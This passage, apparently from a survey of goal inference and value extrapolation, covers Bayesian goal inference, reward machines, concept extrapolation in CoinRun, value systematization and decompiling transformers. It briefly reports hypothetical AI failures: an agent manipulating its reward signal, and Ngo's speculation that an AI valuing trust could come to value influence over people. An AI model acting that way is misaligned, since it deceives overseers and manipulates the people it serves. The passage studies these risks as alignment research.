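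We then put the agent in cell 3 of the seven-cell corridor, with the lamp in cell 2, and it steps left. The lamp goal gives this step a probability of 0.9 and the other goal gives it 0.05, so

$$P(\text{lamp} \mid b) = \frac{0.3 \times 0.9}{0.3 \times 0.9 + 0.7 \times 0.05} \approx 0.885.$$

If the agent then stays at the lamp, the probability rises to 99.3%.

That figure holds only if there are just two candidates. The rule `9 - world.length`, from the section on anti-unification, picks the same cells as the lamp goal in both corridors. If we included it, the evidence would support both equally, and only their priors would separate them. The calculation also relies on the normative assumption that the agent usually acts well.

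*Interpreting actions by attributing compositional desires* (Velez-Ginorio, Siegel and colleagues, 2017) applied the rule to goals that combine simple destinations using "and", "or" and "then". Its prior favours shorter expressions. Suppose an agent visits place A and then place C, which are equally near. The goals "A then C" and "A and C" are equally long, but an agent with the second goal could go in either order and would visit A first only half the time. The odds are therefore 2 to 1 in favour of "A then C". If the agent does the same the next day, they become 4 to 1.

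Velez-Ginorio and colleagues asked 33 people to rate possible desires after seeing pictures of an agent's route on one or two days. People became more confident that the order mattered when the agent repeated it. Over all 19 trials, the model's predictions had a correlation of 0.92 with people's ratings. The correlation was 0.80 for a simpler model that checked only whether the route satisfied a desire and how short the desire was. The three desires rated in each trial came from the model, so the experiment couldn't reveal any that people would have thought of but the model did not generate.

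A grammar can generate infinitely many goals, so an observer can't apply Bayes' rule to each one. In *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples*, Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues (2024) describe a method that proposes goals related to the subgoals an agent has already achieved, then discards those that would make the agent's actions irrational. They tested it on a task in which people watch someone stack lettered blocks and guess the word being spelled. The method was about as accurate as exact inference over hundreds of goals, used a fraction of the computation, and reproduced people's tendency to be misled by the first few letters.

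*Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (2025) applies Bayes' rule to programs that describe how the agent chooses its actions, with no separate goal or planner. In the corridor, such a program could be "step right until cell 4". This may be enough to predict an agent that acts from habit, but it doesn't identify the goal the habit serves.

### Six shots at a bin

In *Goal Inference using Reward-Producing Programs in a Novel Physics Environment*, Davidson, Todd and colleagues (2025) tried to infer people's goals from their behaviour. They built a game like Angry Birds, in which the player chooses the power and angle of a shot and the ball then bounces among bins, conveyor belts and portals. Participants invented a goal for each of five levels, assigned points to each outcome, and recorded at least six attempts. One participant gave 10 points for landing the ball in the top bin, 5 for getting it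 over the conveyor belts without hitting a portal, and −5 for hitting the portal.

After exclusions, 394 goals remained. A language model drafted the translations of these goals into programs, and the researchers checked and corrected them. For the inference test, they used the 354 goals with at least six recorded attempts, more than one of which had scored.

In each test, the program received one participant's shots and between two and eight goals that people had invented for the same level, and had to identify the participant's own goal. There are 100 levels of power and 360 angles, so the researchers could simulate all 36,000 possible shots and score each under every goal. They smoothed the scores so that a near miss got some credit, then converted them into probabilities, with higher-scoring shots more likely. Multiplying the probabilities of the participant's shots under a goal gives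 *P*(*b* | *g*). All the goals had the same prior, so the program picked the one with the highest *P*(*b* | *g*).

It did substantially better than chance for every number of goals. With four goals to choose from, it beat chance on all ten versions of the levels, though accuracy varied considerably between them. Davidson and colleagues describe it as far from perfect.

One reason is that a single shot provides little evidence. If every shot were equally likely, a shot's negative log probability would be ln 36,000, or about 10.49. The average was 9.61 on goals that the researchers had not used to tune the method, so knowing the participant's goal made a typical shot only about 2.4 times as probable as it would be if shots were random. The method assumes that participants were always trying for the highest score, but many shots missed, and some participants may have been deliberately demonstrating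 a range of outcomes.

The correct goal was also always on the list. Davidson and colleagues leave to future work the harder problem of searching the whole language for a program that explains the shots. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025) attempts a version of this for robots, inferring open-ended Python programs from a few demonstrations.

### Order, counting and variables

Suppose the corridor agent must touch the lamp in cell 4 and then return to cell 0. In cell 2, it should step right on the way out and left on the way back. If its reward depends only on its current cell, the best action in cell 2 is the same both times, so no such reward can require this behaviour.

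A *reward machine* solves the problem by adding a small memory. It has one state for "lamp not yet touched" and another for "lamp touched", and gives the reward for reaching cell 0 only in the second state. Davidson and colleagues' interpreter turns goal programs into machines of this kind. Similarly, "touch the lamp three times" needs a state for each number of touches so far, and a game that gives a point for each *different* ball needs a record of which balls have already been counted. Variables let a goal apply in other rooms, because `?b` can refer to balls that weren't in the original room.

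Ordinary rewards can't express some goals, even ones that need no memory. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) describes a theorem that, for some sets of acceptable policies, no reward function gives every acceptable policy a higher value than every unacceptable one. For example, we might want a driver who uses two streets in turn to keep to the same side on both, whether left or right. Let *L*₁, *R*₁, *L*₂ and *R*₂ be the total rewards for driving on each side of each street. The acceptable policies get *L*₁ + *L*₂ and *R*₁ + *R*₂, and the unacceptable ones get *L*₁ + *R*₂ and *R*₁ + *L*₂. Both pairs have the same sum, so the acceptable policies can't both get more than the unacceptable ones. A program can express this goal by checking whether the driver kept to the same side on both streets.

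A reward on states may also work in one environment and fail in another. Xie, Gao and Zhu (2020), in *Generalized Inverse Planning*, discuss an agent that should reach a goal without first hitting a bad state, where even the best action leads to the bad state with probability *p*. If reaching the goal is worth 1 and *p* is 0.1, any penalty above 0.16 for the bad state produces the right behaviour. If *p* is 0.3, the penalty has to exceed 0.48. A penalty of 0.3 inferred from the first environment would therefore produce the wrong behaviour in the second, although the instruction "avoid the bad state until you reach the goal" is the same in both.

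Xie and colleagues' method learns a ranking of states in which later states in the demonstrations rank higher than earlier ones. It then scores a sequence of *m* states by how well its order agrees with the ranking:

$$\tau = \frac{2}{m(m-1)} \sum_{j<k} d(s_j, s_k),$$

where *d* is 1 if the later state ranks higher, −1 if it ranks lower and 0 if they tie. Suppose the demonstrations show someone folding a shirt's left sleeve, then its right sleeve, and then folding it in half. Doing this in the same order scores 1. Folding it in half first puts two of the three pairs in the wrong order and scores −1/3.

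In the first experiment, the method learned from demonstrations with *p* = 0.1 and still behaved correctly with *p* = 0.3, whereas a standard inverse reinforcement learning method headed for the bad state. The two methods differed little when the new *p* was below 0.24, and neither learned anything useful when it was above 0.85.

In the second experiment's ritual, a chief took all the torches from one place, then some bamboo from another, and finally four pieces of clay from a third. Both methods used the same language of concepts, such as "all" and "the number of", and both handled a change from five objects to six. When the new environment allowed the places to be visited in any order, only Xie and colleagues' method followed the chief's order, with an average τ of 0.96.

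These successes rely on assumptions that suited the tasks. There were five torches in the demonstrations, so "take all the torches" and "take five torches" fitted equally well. The method also treats order as part of the goal. If the chief had fetched the torches first only because they were nearest, the method would have preserved an order that didn't matter.

Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations*, infer conditions on whole sequences of behaviour, which one can write in temporal logic. One of their examples is a robot that must reach a charging point, avoid lava, and dry off before charging if it has been in water. Their method compares how often the demonstrators satisfy a condition with how often an agent acting at random would. If these shares are *q* and *r*, with *q* at least as large as *r*, the likelihood of *n* demonstrations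 is proportional to

$$\exp\!\left( n \left[ q \ln\frac{q}{r} + (1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-r} \right] \right).$$

A condition that every sequence satisfies gets a value of 1, because *q* and *r* are equal. If nine out of ten demonstrations satisfy a condition that random behaviour satisfies a tenth of the time, the value is 9⁸, or about 43 million. Like maximum entropy goal-directedness, the value measures how unlikely the behaviour is to be an accident. But accidental details can also raise it. If every demonstration happens to pass to the left of the lava, adding "pass on the left" makes the condition harder to satisfy at random and so increases its likelihood. A suitable prior or a limited set of candidate conditions is needed to counteract this.

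The inferred conditions are easy to combine because "and" means the same thing whatever it joins, whereas adding two reward functions may produce a poor compromise. *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (2026) addresses the related problem of inferring the reward machine itself.

### What the grammar contributes

An observer can only recover goals that the language can express. Davidson and colleagues developed their language while translating the games, adding to it when they met something new, so it suits those games. They still left out two games as too complex, one of which referred to the game's own controls. They also note that it isn't obvious how to write a goal like "I want to do well in school" as a program. A general language such as Python can express far more, but the observer then relies more on whatever proposes the programs.

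A language also favours goals it can express briefly. Suppose an agent visits A one day and C the next, and that A, B and C are equally near. We give each expression a prior that halves with every extra word, so "A or C" gets 1/8 and "A or B or C" gets 1/32. An agent with the first goal would make these two choices with probability 1/4, and one with the second goal with probability 1/9. Multiplying priors by likelihoods gives 1/32 and 1/288, so the odds are 9 to 1 that the agent doesn't want to go to B.

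If the language also includes the word "any", meaning "any of the three places", the observer reaches a different conclusion from the same behaviour. "Any" has a prior of 1/2, which multiplied by 1/9 gives 1/18. That beats the 1/32 for "A or C" by 16 to 9, so the observer concludes that B would probably do just as well. Velez-Ginorio and colleagues say that "any", "if" and "not" are probably among the words people use when interpreting actions, and that different words may need different priors.

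This example is only arithmetic. Neither Velez-Ginorio and colleagues nor Davidson and colleagues inferred goals from the same behaviour with two different grammars. Velez-Ginorio and colleagues tested a simpler model, but it changed how desires lead to actions and kept the same grammar. Davidson and colleagues considered comparing their language with one that couldn't combine parts, but found such a language hard to imagine. They instead stopped their search from swapping parts between games, which greatly reduced the fitness of the games it found.

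Their other experiments suggest that the grammar contributes less to a realistic prior than one might expect. In one, they generated over six million programs from the grammar alone, choosing each rule as often as it occurred in the human games. Only 11 of these programs passed a basic coherence check, which all 98 human games passed. In another, they removed the two features that recorded what players had managed to do in the room, which was knowledge the grammar did not supply. The share of generated games in which every part had been achieved by at least one participant fell from 76% to 29%.

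Byers, Zhao and Niv (2024), in *Modeling Goal Selection with Program Synthesis*, show how a grammar can depend on its environment. They simulated agents that choose their own goals in a puzzle where shapes change one another. Their hand-written grammar makes symmetrical arrangements short to describe, as in `three(circle)`. The goals it ranked highest were mostly the same as those of an optimal planner, which had computed how hard each of the 5,832 possible arrangements was to reach. They overlapped because the puzzle's rules make some symmetrical arrangements easy to reach. Byers and colleagues expect that under different rules the same grammar would probably no longer rank easy goals highest.

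## Extending a goal to situations it was not defined for

A goal is defined in terms of a model of the world, which may turn out to be wrong. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) gives the example of an agent that has learned classical physics and tries to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which it works out from the movement of atoms. In quantum physics atoms are not clearly defined objects, so if the agent switches to a quantum model, that model may not include them at all. De Blanc calls this an *ontological crisis*, where an ontology is the agent's model of what the world contains. Even if someone has recovered the goal correctly, the agent can no longer tell which outcomes satisfy it.

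Designers could avoid the problem by defining the goal in terms of the agent's sensory inputs, which stay the same whatever model it uses. AIXI, for example, maximises a reward signal. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because designers care about changes in the world, and the agent may learn to manipulate the signal instead of making those changes.

### Carrying a utility function to a new model

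De Blanc's agent believes it is in a corridor of four cells, A, B, C and D. It can move left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its utility is 1 in cell D, the right end, and 0 elsewhere. It then discovers that the corridor has five cells, numbered 1 to 5.

De Blanc's solution is to translate new states into old ones and apply the old utility function to the result. The translation φ gives, for each new state, a probability for each old state. The utility of a new state is then the average

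$$U_1(j) = \sum_i \phi_{ij}\, U_0(i).$$

The translation should depend only on the structure of the two models, not on how anyone labels their states. If the models have the same structure, φ should match them up exactly, and if they are nearly the same, it should nearly do so. De Blanc therefore also defines a translation in the other direction, written φ⁻¹ although it may not be a true inverse, and chooses the pair that lets each model imitate the other as well as possible. This means minimising

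$$\sum_x D(T_1^x \,\|\, \phi^{-1}T_0^x\phi) + D(A_1 \,\|\, A_0\phi) + \sum_x D(T_0^x \,\|\, \phi T_1^x\phi^{-1}) + D(A_0 \,\|\, A_1\phi^{-1}).$$

*T<sup>x</sup>* contains the transition probabilities for action *x*, *A* contains the probabilities of what the agent sees in each state, and the subscripts 0 and 1 mark the old and new models. *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, added up over all the states. (The formula printed in the paper has an extra factor in the two terms with *A*. This version follows the paper's description in words.)

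A computer search that started from random values and improved them step by step found several different solutions. The best after ten runs was this φ:

| Old cell | New cell 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The new utilities are the bottom row, so the agent should stand in cell 5, the new right-hand end. De Blanc considers this the most intuitive answer.

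The fit is imperfect. Suppose the agent moves left from cell 3 to cell 2. To predict this with the old model, we translate cell 3 into B or C with about equal probability, move left to A or B, and translate back. The result is cell 1 with probability 51%, cell 2 with 36% and cell 3 with 13%. No translation can avoid all such errors, because the corridors have different lengths. De Blanc observes that translating a state into the other model and back nearly recovers the original, but cell 3 returns to itself only 28% of the time.

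De Blanc calls the method ad hoc, and several of its choices are arbitrary. It weights all cells equally, including those the agent seldom visits, and does the same for movement and vision. Other weights might lead to a different φ. The search may also stop at a different solution if it starts from a different point.

More seriously, the utility function plays no part in choosing φ. Suppose the goal had been to stand in cell C, one step from the right-hand end and two steps from the left-hand end. In the new corridor, cell 4 is one step from the right-hand end and cell 3 is two steps from the left-hand end. The translated utilities are 1 for cell 4 and about 0.5 for cell 3, so the agent goes to cell 4. That is wrong if the designer had put something useful two steps from the left. Even for the original goal, de Blanc admits that someone might make a strained case for cell 4, which is three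 steps from the left. The old utility function only assigns 1 to cell D and doesn't record why the designer chose that cell.

The method also requires a finite number of states and the same sensors and actions in both models, and it takes too much computation for large models.

### Why values are harder to extend than predictions

The agent could discover the fifth cell by walking along the corridor, but that wouldn't reveal where the designer now wanted it to stand. Stuart Armstrong, who proved with Mindermann that a policy doesn't determine a reward function, makes a more general argument of this kind in *Value generalisation Theory of Change* (2026). He argues that an agent with unlimited observations and computing power could settle how to extend its factual predictions, but that extending its values would still involve moral choices that observations don't settle.

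Scientists can also discard concepts from a factual model when those concepts stop being useful. They refined the concept of heat but gave up vitalism, the theory that living things contain a special force. An agent whose goal is to prevent human suffering can't give up the concept of suffering merely because its new model makes good predictions without it. It has to find something in the new model for the word to refer to.

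There may be more than one way to extend a goal to new situations. In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, a 2022 podcast interview, Armstrong points out that the everyday idea of temperature has led to two modern concepts. Physicists define temperature by how energy changes with entropy, while neuroscientists study how people feel heat and cold. An agent asked to keep a room warm could know all of the physics and neuroscience and still have to choose between the thermometer reading and how warm the people in the room feel.

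People's opinions are observable, so an agent with unlimited observations could predict what well-informed people would say if nobody put pressure on them. But Armstrong argues in a companion post that deciding what counts as pressure already requires a value judgement. "Do this or your child dies; no time to explain" puts enormous pressure on a parent, but most parents would want to hear it if it were true. The agent therefore seems to need a normative assumption about whose answers count and under what conditions, although the choice of conditions often makes no difference. For example, Armstrong notes that a car painted a new colour is obviously still a car.

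Armstrong also claims, less convincingly, that getting better at extending factual concepts will probably not help with extending values. In the interview, Armstrong considers an AI trained on videos of happy people, which might aim for more such videos or for actual happy people. Armstrong believes, but has not proved, that an AI with a good model of the world would find the second possibility fairly easily. If so, factual knowledge can help an AI find the right goal, even if it isn't enough for the AI to choose between the possible goals.

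### Keeping several extrapolations

*Concept extrapolation* is Armstrong's term for extending a concept to situations where its old definition no longer works. He proposes generating several extensions that fit the old data before finding out which one people want.

Armstrong's company, Aligned AI, published a test of this in *Benchmark for successful concept extrapolation/avoiding goal misgeneralization* (2022). In the labelled images, every smiling face has "HAPPY" written across it and every unsmiling face has "SAD". In some of the unlabelled images, the word doesn't match the expression. An algorithm must learn one classifier for expressions and another for words, so that a person can then choose between them by answering a single question. The company's method scored 0.925 when 10% of the unlabelled images were mismatched. Mostly random behaviour can score 0.75.

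One commenter objected that this is just clustering, since anyone who sorts the images into four groups can build both classifiers. But that leaves open how an algorithm would determine that there are four groups. In the interview, Armstrong describes images that show the same digit twice, one above the other. People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but an algorithm could classify the images by any single curve of either one. The unlabelled images determine which features are worth separating, because they show which ones do not always occur together.

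*ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for finding the candidates by training several classifiers that must all fit the labelled data. ACE selects unlabelled inputs on which the classifiers already disagree and trains them to disagree more confidently there. Suppose one classifier gives an image a 70% chance of being "happy" and another gives it 40%. The probability that the first labels it "happy" and the second "sad" is then 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42. If both give 90%, it is only 0.09. With 100 unlabelled images and an assumed disagreement rate of at least 10%, ACE picks the five most likely images for each of the two ways of disagreeing and trains for disagreement only on those.

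ACE's performance depends on the disagreement rate it assumes. With the rate set to 50%, it beat its competitors when the concepts disagreed on at least half the images, but did poorly when they disagreed on fewer. Daniels and colleagues also warn that the classifiers may learn to disagree about something irrelevant. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* reports that the success of such methods depends on the unlabelled data and the learning algorithm, and that generating more classifiers doesn't make up for a bad choice of either.

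Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) tried ACE on CoinRun, the game in which trained agents ran to the right-hand end and ignored the coin. After ordinary training, their agent explored 50 levels where the coin had moved, without receiving any reward. ACE produced two candidate reward functions, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for getting the coin. A person can choose between them by comparing two pictures. Once the coin candidate was selected, the agent trained with it as the reward for another 100,000 steps on the new kind of level. A "prudent" agent instead maximised the average of the two candidates, so no person had to choose. The researchers tested the agents on 50,000 levels.

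| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Random moves to the right | 55.50% |
| Ordinary training | 59.13% |
| Prudent | 65.42% |
| Coin candidate selected | 71.70% |

The paper's subtitle, *Solving Goal Misgeneralisation*, overstates the result, because the best agent still missed the coin in 28% of levels. Unlike the agent with ordinary training, it had also trained on levels with the coin moved, so some of its advantage may come from familiarity. But its behaviour suggests its goal had changed. In one level, the ordinary agent ran past the coin and kept jumping against the right-hand wall, while the ACE agent went back for the coin.

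One answer was enough because there were two candidates and the pictures showed where they differed. Randomly chosen examples are less efficient. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, prove that one can identify the best of *N* candidates with probability at least 1 − δ from

$$m = \frac{2\,(\ln 2N + \ln(1/\delta))}{\Delta^2}$$

labelled examples, where Δ is the difference between the error rates of the best candidate and the second best. For two candidates and δ = 0.05, a difference of 0.5 requires 36 labels and a difference of 0.1 requires 877. Having 20 candidates instead of two only raises the 36 to 54, so it costs little to keep extra candidates. In the interview, Armstrong calls asking a human a stopgap for current systems, and considers it a bigger challenge to get the right extrapolation onto the list at all.

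Absurd extrapolations are also hard to keep off the list. AXRP's host, Daniel Filan, imagines someone who wants a high bank balance. As with "grue", the evidence also fits a goal of having a high balance until the Bitcoin blockchain, a record that keeps growing, reaches a certain length, and a low balance after that. A prudent agent that averaged the two goals would become indifferent to the balance once the blockchain reached that length. Armstrong would ignore sudden reversals unless something in the person's preferences hinted at them, because human values seldom work that way and most people wouldn't want theirs to. This is a reasonable normative assumption, but a designer has to build it in.

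### Replacing many values with a few

Another way to extend values is to look for a simpler value that covers them. *Value systematization* (Ngo, 2023) defines this as learning to represent one's earlier values as special cases of simpler and broader ones. It describes a trade-off between simplicity and *conservatism*, or preserving the values one already has.

Utilitarianism is Ngo's clearest example. Utilitarians start with much the same moral intuitions as other people but come to care mainly about maximising welfare. This goal accounts for many of those intuitions and gives answers where the intuitions don't, but it also requires utilitarians to accept some conclusions most people reject. Less drastic examples include extending concern for the people around us to a much wider circle, and turning many separate worries about harm to nature into an identity as an environmentalist. A child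 who likes winning games may become an adult who wants large-scale achievements.

Ngo thinks AI systems might do something similar, though perhaps less than people do. An AI that valued emotional connections with people and appearing trustworthy might come to value influence over people. One that valued obedience and human morality might come to value doing what people would have wanted under ideal conditions. Ngo acknowledges that this is very speculative. Values can also become narrower. For example, an AI that values acquiring resources could end up valuing money if money is the only resource in its training settings.

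The commenter Thane Ruthenis asks why anyone who values X, Y and Z would rewrite themselves to value W instead. If W sums up the other three, it might be a useful shortcut for making plans, but they would still check those plans against X, Y and Z. Someone who cares only about Alice and Bob might work to improve the world economy for their sake without starting to care about everyone in it. Ruthenis suspects that people who make the switch have lost track of what they originally wanted.

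Ngo replies that the old values were often too vague to keep. Before Darwin, people could see that organisms suited their surroundings, but their idea of fitness was mixed up with theology, and evolutionary theory changed that idea. Similarly, someone with two conflicting moral rules may have no way to resolve the conflict until they find a more general principle. Ruthenis answers that such people still act, so one of the rules must matter more to them. Another commenter asks why they shouldn't follow whichever intuition feels stronger at the time.

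Another objection is that an explicit principle only describes someone's values, and the description can be wrong. A person who follows the principle where it misdescribes their values will probably feel bad, because they still hold those values.

### Discovery or replacement?

Ngo compares utilitarianism to relativity, which includes Newton's mechanics as a special case. Physicists could test relativity against new observations, but if Armstrong is right, people can't test values that way. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith compares systematising ethics to fitting a curve to data. He notes that people who deny independent moral facts have yet to explain what would make someone's existing intuitions wrong, or why a simpler curve would correct them.

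We can still compare the new value with the old ones. If the new value is a discovery about the old ones, it should agree with them wherever they were clear, and the person's existing reasons should favour it over other simple values that also agree.

Ngo gives an example that fails this test. Someone values honesty for its own sake, becomes a utilitarian, concludes that honesty matters only for its effects, and starts lying whenever it is useful. The old value prohibited those lies, so utilitarianism has replaced it.

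In other cases, whether someone discovers a principle or decides on it depends on their reasons. Suppose a person refuses to lie to friends, customers or voters. Both "never lie" and "never lie to anyone who trusts you" cover all three, but only the second permits lying to an attacker who demands to know where a friend is hiding. If the person has always objected to lying because it betrays trust, they can discover the second principle in the values they already hold. If they have never had any such reason, both principles go beyond their old values, and they have to decide which to adopt.

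Ruthenis and Ngo disagree about a case in which someone wants a particular gear in a machine to keep turning, then realises that they would be happy with a replacement as long as it drove the piston. Ngo counts this as a change of value, while Ruthenis thinks the person has learned what they valued all along. The description fits both accounts because it leaves out why the person originally cared about the gear.

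Ngo's reply is strongest when the old values contradict each other. In the trolley problem, many people approve of pulling a lever that diverts a runaway trolley, killing one person to save several. They condemn pushing someone onto the tracks for the same purpose, yet believe that whether one uses a lever or one's hands makes no moral difference. No principle can preserve all three judgements, so rejecting one of them doesn't by itself mean that a principle replaces the old values. But the contradiction doesn't determine which judgement to give up. A utilitarian would accept the push, and someone else might decide that using one's hands does matter.

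Legal equality is also a mixed case. Armstrong regards extending "all men are created equal" to votes for women as a successful extrapolation, even though it contradicted what the phrase's writers intended. But Armstrong also describes legal equality as something people constructed from many inconsistent feelings about fairness, and suspects they might construct something else if they started again from the same feelings.

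A goal's clarity and coherence are not evidence that it was discovered. C. Thi Nguyen's *Value Capture* describes people who adopt an institution's metrics as their own values. Their values become clear and coherent but also narrower, because institutions need metrics that are easy to measure at scale. For example, a keen reader who starts counting finished books has a simpler goal than before, but may start avoiding long books.

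## Extracting programs and goals from trained neural networks

An agent's code can reveal more about its goal than its behaviour does, but the code of a trained neural network consists mostly of numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the network performs its task, and nobody writes down how it works. Researchers who have the weights can run the network on any input but can't read it, much like an analyst with a program in machine code.

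*Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) presents a decompiler that translates small transformers, the type of network behind language models, into D-RASP programs. D-RASP is a dialect of RASP, a programming language whose operations mirror those of a transformer.

### Rewriting a transformer exactly

A transformer reads its input as a series of tokens, which here are single characters or numbers. At each position it keeps a vector (a list of numbers), which starts as the sum of one vector for the token and another for its position. Components called *attention heads* then bring in information from earlier positions, and small networks called MLPs process the vector at each position separately. Both add their results to the vector, so by the last layer it is a sum of many contributions, and its numbers rarely mean anything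 individually.

D-RASP keeps these contributions apart. A program starts with two variables, `token` and `pos`, which record the token and the position number at each place in the input. It then uses four operations:

- `select` scores how relevant each position is to the current one.
- `aggregate` averages a variable over the positions so far, giving more weight to those with higher scores.
- `element_wise_op` applies a function at each position separately.
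- `project` turns a variable into scores for the possible next tokens.

To see how the translation works, consider the score that a head in the first layer gives to position *s* when it is at position *i*. Let *t* stand for the token and *p* for the position number, each written as a vector with a single 1. The weights *E* and *P* turn these into the network's own vectors, and *M* combines the head's remaining weights. Multiplying out the brackets gives

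$$(Et_i + Pp_i)^\top M (Et_s + Pp_s) = t_i^\top (E^\top M E)\, t_s + t_i^\top (E^\top M P)\, p_s + p_i^\top (P^\top M E)\, t_s + p_i^\top (P^\top M P)\, p_s.$$

Each of the four terms becomes one `select` line, and the network's internal vectors no longer appear. The matrix *E*ᵀ*ME* in the first term has a row and a column for every token, so one can look up how strongly "b" attends to "a".

*Layer normalisation* prevents the sum from being split into separate terms, because it divides each vector by the standard deviation of its own numbers, which depends on all the contributions together. Huang and colleagues therefore assume that replacing the division with a fixed scale hardly changes what the network does. They prove that if the replacement is exact, a D-RASP program computes the same outputs as the transformer, and they show how to construct the program from the weights.

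The program has a variable for every path that information can take through the network, so its length grows exponentially with the number of layers. The exact translation of one network with four layers and four heads per layer is 16,201,616 lines long.

### Removing lines and naming what remains

One can test whether part of a program matters by replacing its output with a constant and checking whether the predictions change. Testing millions of lines one at a time would take too long, so Huang and colleagues attach an adjustable gate to each connection in the network and train all the gates together. The training penalises open gates and any departure from the original network's predictions. They first prune connections between whole components and then split the remaining connections into separate lines, so they never have to write out the full program.

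They count a decompilation as successful if the program's *match accuracy* is at least 90%. Match accuracy is the share of inputs on which the program and the network make the same prediction at every position that counted in training. Because the program is compared with the network rather than the correct answers, a faithful program also reproduces the network's mistakes.

Finally, they try to replace each remaining matrix or function with a named operation from a hand-written library. For example, `k==q` selects positions with the same token as the current one, and `k==q-1` selects the position just before the current one. Named operations replaced 34% of the `select` operations, 30% of the `project` operations and 19% of the MLPs. The library is a representational bias, but a gap in it does less harm than a gap in FlashFill's language, because the method can keep the original matrix,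 which someone then has to interpret by eye.

### The most frequent character

One of the tasks is to output the most frequent character in a string. For a transformer with one layer and one head, the exact translation has 13 lines, and pruning leaves three:

```
a1 = aggregate(s=[], v=token)
logits1 = project(inp=a1, op=(inp==out))
prediction = softmax(logits1)
```

Suppose the input is "banana" with a marker at each end, making eight tokens. The empty brackets in the first line mean that no `select` line survived, so the average gives every token equal weight. At the final marker, `a1` contains each token's share of the input: 3/8 for "a", 2/8 for "n", and 1/8 each for "b" and the two markers. The second line uses each token's share as the score for outputting that token. The third line converts the scores into probabilities without changing their order, so the answer is "a". The program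 never refers to position, so rearranging the letters would not change the answer.

Huang and colleagues also trained the network with 16,201,616 lines on this task, and pruning reduced it to an equivalent three-line program. In another test, they trained ten networks from different random starting points. After pruning, the networks had seven different connection patterns, but all ten implemented the same program.

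A similar program determines which symbols may come next in a string of brackets nested at most four deep. It also begins by averaging, which gives each symbol's share of the string rather than its count. But the start marker occurs exactly once, so its share corresponds to a count of one. The program allows another opening bracket only if the share of opening brackets minus the share of closing brackets is less than four times the marker's share.

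### Which networks can be decompiled

The researchers trained networks on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested them on inputs of up to 150. The tasks were 11 algorithmic problems, such as sorting and copying, and 17 formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by a rule. The table shows the results for the network that generalised best on each task.

| | Generalised to longer inputs | Of these, decompiled | Did not generalise | Of these, decompiled |
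|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic problems | 8 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Formal languages | 14 | 9 | 3 | 0 |

The average match accuracy of the successful programs was 95%. Layer normalisation caused the five failures among networks that generalised. One of these networks had learned the rule "never three zeros in a row" perfectly at every length tested, but a fixed scale could not replace its normalisation.

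There were also exceptions in the other direction. Huang and colleagues decompiled two of the ten networks they trained on a task that interleaves three strings, even though none of the ten reached 90% accuracy on the longest inputs. Generalising is therefore strongly, but not perfectly, linked to being readable.

Two networks trained to copy strings without repeated tokens show why the link matters. Both were perfect on the training lengths, but on the longest inputs one scored 99% and the other 0%. The network that scored 99% decompiled into a short program that finds where the current token occurred earlier and outputs the token that followed it, while the other network did not decompile. An observer who saw only their answers on short strings could not have told them apart.

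An agent that has learned only a narrow routine may resemble the second network. Huang and colleagues took six networks that were nearly perfect on the training lengths but failed on longer inputs, and looked for programs that had to match them only on the training lengths. They found such programs for three of the six. The other three relied on something complicated even on inputs where they always gave the right answer. A program that matches a network only on short inputs can't explain what the network does on long ones.

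By analogy, a network trained only in the five-cell corridor might decompile into "step right until cell 4", or into nothing readable. Decompilation can't recover a general program that the network never learned, so the expression `world.lamp` could appear only if the network had learned to use the lamp's position, which its training never required.

These networks had at most four layers, and each learned a single task. Huang and colleagues doubt that a short program could express a whole language model, but suggest that language models may contain short programs for particular tasks. Other researchers have found the copying mechanism described above in real language models.

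### Looking for goals in a game-playing agent

Finding a network's algorithm doesn't by itself show that the network has a goal. Like the egg function, the three-line program could serve several purposes, and it doesn't compare outcomes. A component like the line `target = goal(world)` in the corridor planner would be evidence of a goal, because one could change it to make the agent pursue something else with the same skills.

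*Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent* describes a search for such a component. The agent was a transformer with about five million weights, trained for a billion steps on Craftax, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft. Players gather materials, make tools and fight monsters, and earn rewards for various achievements. Many tasks have prerequisites and draw on the same skills, which the author hoped would encourage the agent to plan and switch between goals.

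The author first looked for the current goal in the agent's *activations*, the intermediate numbers it computes as it plays. A *linear probe* predicts something from a weighted sum of these numbers. The author trained probes to predict the agent's next achievement, the next item it would gather, the next item it would craft, and the next square it would interact with. The probes were accurate, but so were probes that used only the agent's view of the game. If an agent without wood is standing next to a tree, one can guess what it will do next without looking at its activations.

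The author then tried to steer the agent by adding the probes' directions to its activations, but this did not make it pursue other goals. The author concludes that the agent doesn't appear to represent explicit goals. The probes' accuracy is weak evidence for this, because an agent might work out its goal from what it sees and then store it, and both kinds of probe would still do well. The failure of steering is better evidence, but it covers only those four targets and only goals stored in a form that a linear probe can read.

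Editing the weights worked better. The author *fine-tuned* the agent (trained it further) on a new reward, such as one for killing cows and nothing else, while penalising changes to the weights. The author then copied only the weights that had changed most into the original agent. The 12 rewards tested this way also included ones for hunting zombies, making torches, gathering coal and placing stone on water. Copying between 500 and 50,000 of the five million weights was enough for the original agent to do as well on the new reward as the fully fine-tuned one.

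Repeating the fine-tuning with the same reward in different game worlds changed many of the same weights, so the edited weights were not arbitrary. The weights for hunting zombies overlapped considerably with those for hunting skeletons, which requires similar skills. Copying the weights for two rewards at once usually made the agent pursue both.

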